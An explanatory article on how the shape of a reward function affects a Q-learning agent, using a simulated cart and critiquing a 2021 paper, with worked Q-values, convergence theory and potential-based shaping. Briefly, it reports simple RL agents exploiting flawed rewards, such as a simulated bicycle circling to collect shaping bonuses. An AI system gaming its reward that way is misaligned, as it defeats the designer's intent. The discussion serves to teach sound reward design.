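# How the shape of a reward function changes what a reinforcement learner does: quadratic, piecewise-linear and discontinuous rewards compared

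## The learner, its reward and the three shapes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its choices to collect more of it. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. In many tasks a designer writes this rule by hand, usually with several reasonable options. Someone who wants a machine to hold a certain position could subtract points for distance from it, award points for being near it, or award points only inside a narrow band around it. All three rules give their highest reward at that position, but programs trained on them can behave quite differently.

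Mukherjee (2021), in *A Comparison of Reward Functions in Q-Learning*, tried three such rules on a simulated motor-driven cart, which starts at position 0 on a straight track and should come to rest at position 10. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, here the cart's position x. An action is something the learner can do next, here a push to the left or right. A policy is the learner's rule for picking an action in each state, for instance "push right whenever x is below 10". Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the general form of the reward as R(s, a, s′), since it may depend on the state s before the action, the action a and the state s′ that follows. The cart's reward depends only on s′, the position where the cart arrives.

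Mukherjee's cart has momentum, which complicates the arithmetic, so the examples here use a simplified track without it. Positions are the whole numbers from −10 to 20, and at each step the cart moves by −1, 0 or +1. A move beyond either end leaves the cart where it is, and the run goes on forever unless an example adds an ending. The 31 positions and three moves give 93 state–action pairs, few enough to list in a table.

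### Three rewards for one target

With the target at 10, Mukherjee's three formulas are as follows.

- The quadratic penalty is −(x − 10)².
- The bounded linear bonus is 5 − |x − 10| when x lies between 5 and 15, and 0 elsewhere.
- The tiered reward is 5 when x is less than 0.1 from the target, 1 when the distance is between 0.1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere.

| Position x | Quadratic penalty | Bounded linear bonus | Tiered reward |
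|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | −4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | −25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the quadratic penalty is 75 points smaller at 5 than at 0. A cart at 5 is halfway from its start to the target, but each of the other two rewards has the same value at both positions.

The exact edges of the tiers also matter on a whole-number track. Mukherjee's text describes the outer tier as covering distances of less than 1, but the formula includes a distance of exactly 1, so positions 9 and 11 earn a point each. Under the text's definition, they would earn nothing, and the target would be the only one of the 31 positions to earn a reward.

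### From rewards to Q-values

The learner maximises the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counted less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is below 1, and on the simplified track it is 0.9. A reward therefore counts for about 35 percent as much if it comes ten steps later. Discounting also keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite. A cart parked at the target under the tiered reward or the bounded linear bonus collects 5 points at every step, so its return is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Under the quadratic penalty its return is 0, the highest that penalty allows.

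A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose a cart at 7 moves right to 8, continues to 9 and then 10, and stays there. Under the quadratic penalty, the Q-value of that first move is −4 − 0.9 × 1 = −4.9. Under the bounded linear bonus it is 3 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 50 = 47.1, and under the tiered reward it is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 50 = 41.4. The cart makes the same journey in each case, so 47.1 is not a better result than −4.9. The cart's choice of action depends on the differences between the Q-values of the possible actions under one reward. A learner with all 93 correct values would only need to look up the largest one for its current position.

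### The Q-learning update

At the start the learner has none of these values and no model of how the cart moves. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, estimates them from experience. The learner keeps a table with one entry for each state–action pair, and after each step it changes the entry for the pair it has just tried:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

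Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the state the cart has reached. The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry in the table for that new state, which is the learner's current estimate of the rewards that will follow. Discounting it by γ and adding r gives a new estimate of what the action was worth. The bracket is the gap between this estimate and the old entry, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes. Mukherjee used α = 0.05, so each update keeps 95 percent of the old entry, and the starting value still makes up nearly half of the entry after 14 updates.

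Suppose that every entry is zero and the cart moves from 7 to 8. The largest entry for position 8 is zero, so only the immediate reward counts:

- quadratic penalty: 0 + 0.05 × (−4 + 0 − 0) = −0.2
- bounded linear bonus: 0 + 0.05 × (3 + 0 − 0) = +0.15
- tiered reward: 0 + 0.05 × (0 + 0 − 0) = 0

The same move towards the target now has a lower entry under one reward, a higher entry under another and an unchanged entry under the third. The untried moves at position 7 still have entries of zero, so whether this move's entry is negative, positive or zero also affects what the learner tries next.

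Under the tiered reward, the learner first learns about the move from 7 indirectly, through the value of the move from 8. If the cart goes on from 8 to 9 and earns 1 point, the entry for moving right from 8 becomes 0.05. The next time the cart moves from 7 to 8, the update uses that entry and sets the value of the move to 0.05 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.00225. The correct value is 41.4. The effect of a reward spreads backwards through the table one state at a time and is much weaker when it arrives, so the learner needs many passes before the entries far from the target are useful.

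### Exploration

A learner that always took the action with the largest entry could settle early on a poor action and never learn how good the others are. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner takes the action with the largest entry with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε. On the simplified track with ε = 0.1, a third of the random picks also land on the action with the largest entry, so the learner takes that action in about 93 percent of steps and each of the other two in about 3 percent.

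In tasks that run in episodes, any fixed ε above zero leads the learner to visit every state–action pair infinitely often, provided that episodes restart and no group of states can trap the learner (*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, 2026). The simplified track has no traps, since the cart can get from any position to any other. Exploration may also fade with time, as long as the learner still visits every state infinitely often and the fading is slow enough for the learning rates in use (*Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies*, 2018). Mukherjee's schedule lowers ε from 1 to exactly 0 over 30,000 steps, after which the learner stops exploring.

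### When the table converges

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct Q-values with probability 1 if several conditions hold. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often, and rewards must be bounded. The learning rates for each state-action pair must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as they do with a rate of 1/n at the nth visit. The learner must store its values in a look-up table, and the state must contain all the information relevant to what happens next (the Markov property).

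Their proof uses an imaginary card game to show what the learning-rate conditions do. The learner writes each step of its experience on a card and adds the card to the top of a deck, whose bottom card carries the starting values. To take action a in state s, a player goes down from the top until a card shows that pair, then tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the state it records and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks further down. A player who reaches the bottom card collects a starting value and stops.

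Watkins and Dayan showed that the learner's table always equals the table of best achievable returns in this game. As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real task. Because the learning rates have an infinite sum, the chance of reaching the bottom card approaches zero and the starting values stop mattering. Because their squares have a finite sum, the averages over the cards converge. In *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, Regehr and Ayoub (2021) gave a nearly self-contained version of the argument. They also pointed out that the infinite sum already implies that every state-action pair is visited infinitely often, since the learning rates for a pair tried only finitely often would have a finite sum.

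The shape of the reward hardly matters to the theorem, which requires only that rewards be bounded. On a track that ends at −10, even the quadratic penalty never falls below −400. All three rewards therefore meet the condition, and with each of them the learner will eventually find the policy that is best for that reward. The theorem does not guarantee that this policy is the one the designer had in mind, or that the learner will find it quickly.

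On the question of time there is a recent result for learners that keep α constant, as most do in practice. A constant rate breaks the condition on the squares. On the simplified track this does no harm, because the same move always has the same outcome and there is no noise to average away. Where outcomes are random, the entries go on fluctuating around their correct values. Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, nevertheless proved that a table that starts at zero will, with high probability, have every entry within an error e of the truth after a number of steps on the order of

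H⁴/(μe²) + h

leaving aside logarithmic factors. H stands for 1/(1 − γ), μ is the long-run share of steps that the learner spends on its least-visited pair, and h is the longest expected travel time between two pairs, computed on the learner's path run backwards. The bound applies to rewards between 0 and 1, to errors no larger than 1 and to a fixed rule of exploration, so it does not strictly cover an ε-greedy learner, whose behaviour changes with its table. It does give an idea of what is expensive. At γ = 0.9 the factor H⁴ is 10,000, and at γ = 0.99 it is 100 million. Rarely visited pairs are costly too, since halving μ doubles the first term.

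Control problems most easily violate the condition on the state. A cart with momentum needs braking if it rolls through position 10 at speed, but needs no push if it is at rest there. A table indexed by position alone, as Mukherjee's was, has a single row for both cases. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) shows that the update then acquires an extra offset term on top of the usual one. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) proves that the values in such a table still converge when the environment has stable long-run averages, but they yield a near-optimal policy only under further conditions. The problem does not arise on the simplified track, because without momentum the position is the whole state.

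### Four properties of shape

The "shape" of a reward can mean its curvature, its sign, whether it is bounded, or whether it jumps.

Curvature determines how the gain from one step towards the target varies with distance. Under the quadratic penalty, a step from distance d improves the reward by 2d − 1 points, which is 19 points at distance 10 and 1 point at distance 1. The reward is therefore steepest where the cart is furthest from the target. Under the bounded linear bonus, a step towards the target adds 1 point from any distance up to 5.

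A reward is bounded if it stays within fixed limits however far away the cart goes. The quadratic penalty would be unbounded on an endless line, but the ends of the track keep it from falling below −400. The other two rewards stay between 0 and 5 because they go flat, and in the flat region a step towards the target earns exactly as much as a step away from it.

The tiered reward is the only one of the three with jumps. It adds 1 point at distance 1 and 4 more at distance 0.1. On a whole-number track every reward changes in steps, and the tiered reward's jumps become uneven steps. It gives 0, 1 and 5 at positions 8, 9 and 10, where the bounded linear bonus gives 3, 4 and 5.

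Sign is the easiest property to change. The quadratic penalty is never positive and the other two rewards are never negative, but adding 400 to the quadratic penalty would make it non-negative everywhere on the track without changing its shape. In a run that never ends, this change has no real effect. If the cart can end the run by its own actions, the sign matters a good deal because it determines whether the cart loses or gains points with each further step.

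The tiered reward differs from the quadratic penalty in all four respects, so an experiment that swaps one for the other cannot show which difference affected the result. The four can be varied separately. The penalty −|x − 10| keeps the sign of the quadratic but removes its curvature, and capping the quadratic penalty at −25 makes it bounded but leaves it unchanged within 5 positions of the target. In *Reward function and initial values*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat proposed a bell-shaped reward, βe^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance to the goal, β sets the height and σ the width. It is positive, bounded and continuous. Close to the goal it falls roughly with the square of the distance, as the quadratic penalty does, and far away it is almost as flat as the two bonuses.

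## The three rewards tested on one cart

Mukherjee trained a separate learner on each of the three rewards. Only the learner with the tiered reward brought the cart to rest at the target, and Mukherjee concluded that a discontinuous reward of this kind gives the best results. The paper's numbers suggest a different interpretation, that the other two learners failed to learn how to keep the cart at 10, even though all three rewards are highest when it stays there.

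### The cart and the training

A motor drives the cart, and its motion follows the equation

ẍ = αẋ + βV

where x is the position, ẋ the velocity, ẍ the acceleration and V the motor voltage. Here α stands for friction and the motor's own drag, not for the learning rate. Mukherjee set α = −1 and β = 10, so the acceleration is ten times the voltage minus the velocity. With the motor off, the cart coasts and gradually slows to a halt.

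At each step the learner reads the position and picks one of eleven whole-number voltages from −5 to 5. The program works out the motion by Euler's method, which treats the velocity and acceleration as constant over a short interval, normally 0.2 seconds. A round starts with the cart at rest at 0 and ends after 50 steps, or earlier if the cart leaves the track, which runs from −10 to 20. Mukherjee calls thirty rounds a sample, and each learner trained for 100 samples, or at most 150,000 steps. The tables started at zero, the learning rate was 0.05 and the discount factor was 0.9.

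Mukherjee compared the trained learners by how soon the cart settled into a steady motion, how widely it moved after that, and how close to 10 it stayed.

| Reward | Time step | Steps to settle | Settled positions | Total reward per round | Training complete by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty | 0.2 s | 5 | 10 and 8 | −468 | sample 70 |
| Bounded linear bonus | 0.1 s | 10 | 12, 13 and 17 | 86 | sample 40 |
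| Tiered reward | 0.2 s | 4 | 10 | 230 | sample 85 |

The learner with the quadratic penalty moved the cart back and forth between 10 and 8, alternating between −1 and 1 volt. Mukherjee says that with no voltage at 10 the cart would drift away because it is still moving, and that smaller voltages such as 0.1 might help. The learner with the bounded linear bonus did worse. Its cart cycled through 12, 13 and 17, using 1, 4 and −5 volts, and never reached the target. With the tiered reward, the cart reached 10 in 0.8 seconds and stayed there, although training took longest.

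The tiered reward therefore came first on all three measures. In the paper's abstract, Mukherjee attributes this to the reward being discontinuous, but on the web page for the paper, Mukherjee attributes it to the reward being "sparse", meaning zero almost everywhere. The tiered reward is both, and the experiment didn't include a reward with only one of these properties, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

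Mukherjee also compared the winning learner with a proportional controller, a standard tool in control engineering that sets the voltage in proportion to the remaining distance: V = K(10 − x). The learner took 0.8 seconds to bring the cart within 1 unit of the target and keep it there. The controller took 35 steps (7 seconds) with K = 0.2. With K = 0.1 it overshot less and took 23 steps (4.6 seconds).

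### Scoring each path by the other rewards

The table below uses the positions at which each cart settled, as given in the paper, to score each settled motion under all three reward formulas, as an average per step. If the tiered reward had won because it rewards better behavior, the other two learners should at least have scored well under their own rewards.

| Settled motion | Quadratic penalty | Bounded linear bonus | Tiered reward |
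|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 (trained on the quadratic penalty) | −2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 12, 13 and 17 (trained on the linear bonus) | −20.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 10 only (trained on the tiered reward) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The cart parked at 10 has the highest score in every column. Once it has settled, it loses no points under the quadratic penalty, whereas the cart trained on that penalty loses 4 points at every other step.

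This result holds when the approach to the target is included. The tiered learner's cart took four steps to reach 10. If it stayed between 0 and 20 on the way, it lost at most 100 points per step under the quadratic penalty, so its total is no worse than −400. The quadratic learner's total was −468. It lost about 90 of those points in the cycle and the rest in the first five steps, as it approached the target.

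A learner maximises the discounted return, and the cycle is worse than staying put by that measure too. From position 10, alternating between 8 and 10 forever is worth −4/(1 − 0.81), or about −21, while staying put is worth 0. The quadratic learner's table could have held exactly the better policy that the tiered learner found, because both learners had the same cart, time step, voltages and form of table.

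Under the bounded linear bonus, the learner earned 86 points, about a third of the possible 250 (5 points for each of 50 steps). This contradicts Mukherjee's explanation that the learner kept to a wide cycle because the bonus gave it little reason to move closer, since its path "already significantly maximizes the total reward". The cycle earns 5 points every three steps (3 at position 12, 2 at 13 and none at 17), while a cart parked at 10 would earn 15. With discounting, the cycle is worth between 16 and 18 points, depending on where in the cycle one starts counting, compared with 50 for staying at 10. The quadratic learner was not trained on the linear bonus, but its cycle would earn more than twice as much per step under that bonus as the linear learner's cycle does.

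### A wrong request and a failed search

A reward can lead to bad behaviour in two ways. The policy with the highest return may be one the designer does not want, or the learner may fail to find a policy that is both wanted and highest in return. More training or a better learner helps in the second case but makes the first worse, because the learner comes closer to the unwanted policy.

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), separated the two in an experiment on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, it becomes thirsty at random, and its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. The designer's reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students,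 each had an hour to write a reward and choose a learning algorithm.

Booth and colleagues tested each reward without a learner. They used value iteration, which calculates an approximately optimal policy from the known rules of the environment, without trial and error. They then compared that policy's score with the score of the policy that value iteration finds when the score itself is the reward. Only 47 percent of the participants had written a reward that passed this test with food and water in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 points at each step, even though the ranking of the four states seems sensible.

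On the simplified track without momentum, the best policy under each of the three rewards is to go straight to 10 and stay there. With momentum, the rewards may favour different ways of approaching the target, but each is still highest at 10, and a cart at rest there with no voltage stays put. The 2021 results are therefore evidence about learning. They suggest that one learner found a good policy for its reward and two did not. The shape of the reward may have made the search easier or harder, for example through the difference in value between good and bad actions near the target, or through its interaction with the zeros in the starting table. The shape may also have had little to do with it, since the experiment differed from a clean comparison in several other respects.

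### Velocity is missing from the table

Mukherjee's tables record position but not velocity, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem does not cover any of the three learners. The quadratic learner's cycle seems to result from the missing velocity. If the cart always arrived at 10 at rest, choosing 0 volts there would keep it in place without penalty, and that table entry would stay at its starting value of zero. Every other voltage would move the cart off the target and incur a penalty, so its entry would fall below zero as soon as the learner tried it. After trying all eleven voltages at 10, the learner would always choose 0 volts and the cart would stay. But if the cart is sometimes still moving when it reaches 10, 0 volts lets it roll on to a penalized position, and the learner records that penalty in the same 0-volt entry.

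When Q-learning converges with an incomplete state, the values it reaches depend on how the learner explored. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, proved this for learners whose learning rates shrink in the standard way and whose exploration rule does not depend on the Q-table. They also give an example of how much return an agent can lose when part of the state is missing. An agent moves along an endless row of cells. In each cell, one of two actions earns 1 point and moves it forward, and the other loses 1 point and sends it back to the start. Several cells look alike but need different actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that keeps track of its position can earn a return of 10, while the best fixed rule based only on how the current cell looks earns 4.022.

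The loss need not be so large for the cart. The tiered learner had the same incomplete table and still stopped at 10, so at least one good policy needs only the position. But a different reward may change how a learner explores, and therefore the table it learns, even if the same policy is best under both rewards.

### Unequal time steps and a shared exploration schedule

Mukherjee used a time step of 0.1 seconds for the bounded linear bonus because it "leads to better results", and 0.2 seconds for the other two rewards. A round of 50 steps therefore lasted 5 seconds with the linear bonus and 10 seconds with the others. Because the discount factor applies per step, the shorter step also discounts future rewards faster in real time. A reward one second away counts for 35 percent of its value with the shorter step and 59 percent with the longer one. The linear learner was therefore solving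 a somewhat different problem, and it did poorly even with a time step chosen to improve its results.

The time step also complicates the comparison of learning speeds. All three learners followed the same 30,000-step exploration schedule, in which the probability of a random action fell slowly to 0.9 over the first 9,000 steps, quickly to 0.1 by step 21,000, and then slowly to 0. Early in training, the cart usually ran off the track within about 10 steps with the longer time step and within about 40 with the shorter one. A sample of thirty rounds therefore used up about 300 steps of the schedule in the first case and 1,200 in the second. The linear learner may have stopped exploring after far fewer samples than the others because its cart took more steps to run off the track. Its scores rose between samples 20 and 30, and 25 samples of 1,200 steps add up to 30,000, the length of the schedule.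 The linear bonus took 40 samples to learn, the quadratic penalty 70 and the tiered reward 85, but these differences may reflect when random driving ended more than how difficult each reward was to learn.

### The motion does not match the equation

Mukherjee notes that the tiered learner's cart went from rest to 40 metres per second in the first 0.2 seconds, an acceleration of about 200 m/s², and takes this as a sign that the method would be dangerous on a real cart. But under the stated equation, the largest voltage accelerates a cart from rest at only 10 × 5 = 50 m/s², so it could reach at most 10 metres per second after one step. The cart also could not have stopped at 10 metres within 0.8 seconds, because speeding up at 50 m/s² for 0.4 seconds and braking equally hard for another 0.4 would move it only 8 metres.

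The reported positions fit a simpler rule, in which the cart moves by ten times the voltage times the time step. With a step of 0.2 seconds, 1 volt moves it by 2, the distance between 8 and 10. With a step of 0.1 seconds, voltages of 1, 4 and −5 move it by 1, 4 and −5, which gives the cycle from 12 to 13 to 17 and back to 12. A cart that followed the equation would hardly ever land on whole numbers, because friction removes a fifth of its speed at each step of 0.2 seconds.

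A small programming error could explain this. The new velocity should be the old velocity plus the acceleration times the time step. If the program left out the time step, the new velocity would be ẋ + (−ẋ + 10V), where the old velocity cancels, leaving 10V. Four volts would then immediately give 40 metres per second, as reported. The cart could still have some momentum, because the usual form of Euler's method moves it using the velocity from the previous step.

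The same slip would explain why, as Mukherjee found, the tiered learner's trained policy no longer drove the cart along its old path to 10 when α was −1.01 instead of −1. Mukherjee attributes this to the table, which has entries only for certain positions, so a slightly different cart soon reaches positions the table does not cover. Tables do have this weakness, but if the old velocity cancels only when α is exactly −1, then at −1.01 a hundredth of it remains and the cart leaves the whole-number positions almost immediately. The learner would have depended on a cancellation that happened to occur in the simulation.

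If the learner's cart moved by this simpler rule, two of the paper's comparisons change. With a step of 0.2 seconds, a cart that starts at 0 can reach only even positions, so it never stops at 9 or 11 and never earns the 1 point from the outer tier of the tiered reward. The total of 230 fits this, since it equals 46 rewards of 5 points. Mukherjee in effect tested a single reward at a single position, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether a second tier helps.

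The comparison with the proportional controller is also uneven. The stated equation gives the controller's times of 7 and 4.6 seconds when the step is 0.2 seconds, so the controller apparently drove the slower cart. Its formula also limited it to 2 volts in one test and 1 volt in the other, while the learner could use 5. Mukherjee relies on this comparison to claim that the trained learner outperforms the theoretical solutions.

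### One run at one setting

Mukherjee reports one training run for each reward. Because Q-learning explores at random, a second run with the same reward could settle on a different motion. The paper therefore doesn't show how often the tiered learner would stop at 10 or how often the quadratic learner would miss it.

Even with repeated runs, the cart experiment's ranking of the three rewards may well change at another learning rate or discount factor, since it used only one of each. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 versions of the food-and-water reward, ten agents for each version and setting, and ranked the versions by how well the agents did. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the versions again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rankings' agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. Changing only the learning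 rate, from 0.25 to 0.05, gave an agreement of 0.11. For one of the rewards, they repeated the training 1,000 times at each of two discount factors. The average score over a whole training run was between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

Mukherjee put the code on GitHub. It builds on another author's Q-learning program for blackjack and uses that program's exploration schedule. Anyone could use the code to check how the velocity is calculated, give all three rewards the same time step and repeat the training with different random numbers, but nobody appears to have published such a replication.

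*On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control* (Engel and Babuška, 2014) is the closest thing to a controlled version of the experiment, though it is older and uses a different machine. Engel and Babuška trained a simulated robot arm to swing to a set angle and hold it there against gravity. The learner received both the angle and the speed, and chose voltages from a continuous range while learning a policy and a value estimate side by side. They compared a quadratic penalty with penalties based on the absolute value of the error and on its square root, running 50 experiments of 200 trials with each. The average steady-state error, the distance from the target after the motion has settled, was 0.142 radians (about 8 degrees) with the quadratic penalty, 0.045 with the absolute value and 0.249 with the square root.

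The quadratic penalty again left the machine off target when the experiment was repeated with the speed in view. But when Engel and Babuška scored two of the arm's movements by the quadratic reward, the result was the opposite of the cart's. The movement that settled away from the target had a higher discounted return than the one that settled on it, because their reward also penalised speed and the off-target movement slowed down earlier. A better learner would therefore not have fixed the error.

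## Which changes to a reward change the best policy

Some changes to a reward leave the best policy the same in every task, so they cannot cause an error like that of Engel and Babuška's arm. A nonlinear change, such as squaring the distance, can change the best policy, but only in tasks where the learner cannot be exact all the time.

### Changes that make no difference

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the policy with the highest return stays the same.

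Adding a constant c to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged if the run never ends. Each return grows by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). Adding 400 to the quadratic penalty on the simplified track raises all 93 correct Q-values by 4,000 and leaves the differences between them unchanged. It can still affect how quickly the learner finds those values, since entries that start at zero now have to rise by thousands of points. *Reward Centering* (2024) describes subtracting the average reward instead. In problems without an end, this sped up several versions of Q-learning, most of all with discount factors close to 1, where c/(1 − γ) is largest.

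A designer can also add rewards that differ from one move to the next. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a safe recipe for this, called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and adds the following to the reward for each move from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The tiered reward is zero at most positions. If the potential is minus the distance to the target, it is −3 at position 7. A move right to 8 then adds 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 points to the reward, staying put adds 0.3, and a move left subtracts 0.6. The learner therefore gets information about direction from its first step, long before it reaches a tier.

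Over a whole run these extra rewards cancel. If the cart passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term, so these terms cancel and only −Φ(s₀) is left. That term depends on where the cart started, which no action can change.

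From position 7 the extra rewards therefore come to 3 points by any route. A cart that goes straight to the target collects 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 3. A cart that first waits a step at 7 collects 0.3 + 0.9 × 3 = 3, and one that first moves left collects −0.6 + 0.9 × 4 = 3. Every Q-value at position 7 rises by 3, so the value of moving right goes from 41.4 to 44.4 and its lead over the other moves stays the same. From a given position, the extra rewards add the same amount under bad policies as under good ones, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is nearly optimal under the original. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the potential can still change what the learner tries early on, in the same way as different starting Q-values would.

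Bonuses that don't cancel over a round trip can change the best policy completely. Klassen's slides (2016) give the example of a bicycle that must travel through a few places to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point each time it goes forward and back, forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 from each place to the next, a move back loses an extra 3 points, and the round trip loses 2 points, as it did originally. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles around its starting point.

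When runs can end, the final state must have a potential of zero, because no later move will cancel its potential out of the sum. This is why adding a constant to every reward is safe only in endless runs. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). For c = 400 and γ = 0.9, that potential is −4,000. A move that ends the run must raise the potential from −4,000 to 0, so it should earn an extra 4,000 points. Adding the constant gives it only 400, so the best policy may change.

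*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also gives a converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about that task. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the proof relies on an assumption about which transitions are possible, and later authors weakened that assumption. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

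Two rewards with very different numbers can have the same best policy. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) therefore replaces plain numerical distance with measures that ignore scale, constant shifts and potential-based shaping.

### When bending a reward matters

The quadratic penalty, the linear bonus and the tiered reward all have the same best policy on the simplified track, even though none of these changes turns the first into either of the others. A cart that goes straight to 10 and stays there is at least as close to the target at every step as it would be under any other policy. It therefore collects the highest available reward at every step under any rule that never gives more points for a greater distance.

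The shape matters when one policy is closer at some steps and another is closer at others. Suppose a machine can follow only two policies. Policy A is always off by 2. Policy B is exact on three steps out of four and off by 6 on the fourth.

| Reward | Policy A, per step | Policy B, average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty | −4 | (0 + 0 + 0 − 36)/4 = −9 |
| Bounded linear bonus | 3 | (5 + 5 + 5 + 0)/4 = 3.75 |
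| Tiered reward | 0 | (5 + 5 + 5 + 0)/4 = 3.75 |

Policy A is better under the quadratic penalty, and policy B is better under the other two rewards. A discount factor of 0.9 doesn't change this ranking, wherever in B's cycle the discounted sum starts.

Curvature alone can produce this reversal. The piecewise-linear penalty −|x − 10| gives A −2 and B −1.5 per step, so B wins. Under the quadratic penalty capped at −25, A still wins, with −4 per step against B's −6.25.

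The limit matters when B's bad fourth step gets worse. A becomes better once that step is off by more than 4 under the quadratic penalty, or by more than 8 under the straight penalty. Under the linear bonus and the tiered reward, B stays ahead even if the step is off by 500, because neither reward goes below zero.

Which preference is right depends on the task. If the machine drills holes and a hole in the wrong place is scrap, B is better, because it ruins one piece in four while A ruins every piece. If an error of 6 breaks the drill, A is clearly better. A designer who picks a reward formula because it looks natural is also choosing between these preferences, perhaps without noticing.

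### Where to wait for a parcel

The cart must make a similar compromise when the target is uncertain. Suppose it must choose where to wait before a parcel lands on the track. The parcel lands at 0, 1, 2 or 10, with probabilities 0.35, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25, and its landing place is the target in each reward formula. The table gives the average reward for five waiting places.

| Waiting place | Quadratic penalty | Bounded linear bonus | Tiered reward |
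|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −26.00 | 3.15 | **1.95** |
| 1 | −20.80 | **3.20** | 1.55 |
| 2 | −17.60 | 2.85 | 1.20 |
| 3.1 | **−16.39** | 2.03 | 0 |
| 10 | −64.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Under the quadratic penalty, the best waiting place is the mean landing place, 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.1. The average squared distance from any waiting place w is (w − 3.1)² + 16.39, where 16.39 is the variance of the landing place. The cart's choice of w affects only the first term, which is zero at w = 3.1. On a whole-number track the cart would wait at 3, where the parcel never lands, so it would never catch one.

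Under the linear bonus, the best place for the cart is 1, where the average bonus is 0.35 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.20 × 4 = 3.20. Moving from 0 to 1 takes the cart a step away from a landing place with probability 0.35 and a step closer to two places with a combined probability of 0.40, so it gains 0.05 points on average. Moving from 1 to 2 takes it a step away from places with a combined probability of 0.55 and a step closer to one with probability 0.20, so it loses 0.35 points on average. The best place is the median of the nearby cluster, where the probabilities on either side are as nearly equal as possible. The landing place at 10 has no effect, because its bonus is zero anywhere near the cluster.

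Under the tiered reward, the cart should wait at position 0, the most likely landing place, where it earns an average of 0.35 × 5 + 0.20 × 1 = 1.95. The outer tier is worth too little to justify moving towards the middle of the cluster. If that tier gave more than about 2.14 points instead of 1, the best place to wait would be position 1.

In forecasting, it is well known that the mean minimizes expected squared error and the median minimizes expected absolute error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses a simulation of a volatile asset price to show how much the choice of score can matter. One forecaster knows the process behind the price and forecasts its true mean each day, while a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The informed forecaster has the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.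 The price is usually small and occasionally very large, so its median is less than half its mean. When the informed forecaster reports the median instead, their absolute error falls to 0.86, below the pessimist's.

Designers can also compromise by using Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) reports that the Australian Bureau of Meteorology uses it to compare forecasts of temperature and wind speed. If the loss switches from quadratic to linear at a distance of 2, the cart should wait at about 1.47, between the median and the mean.

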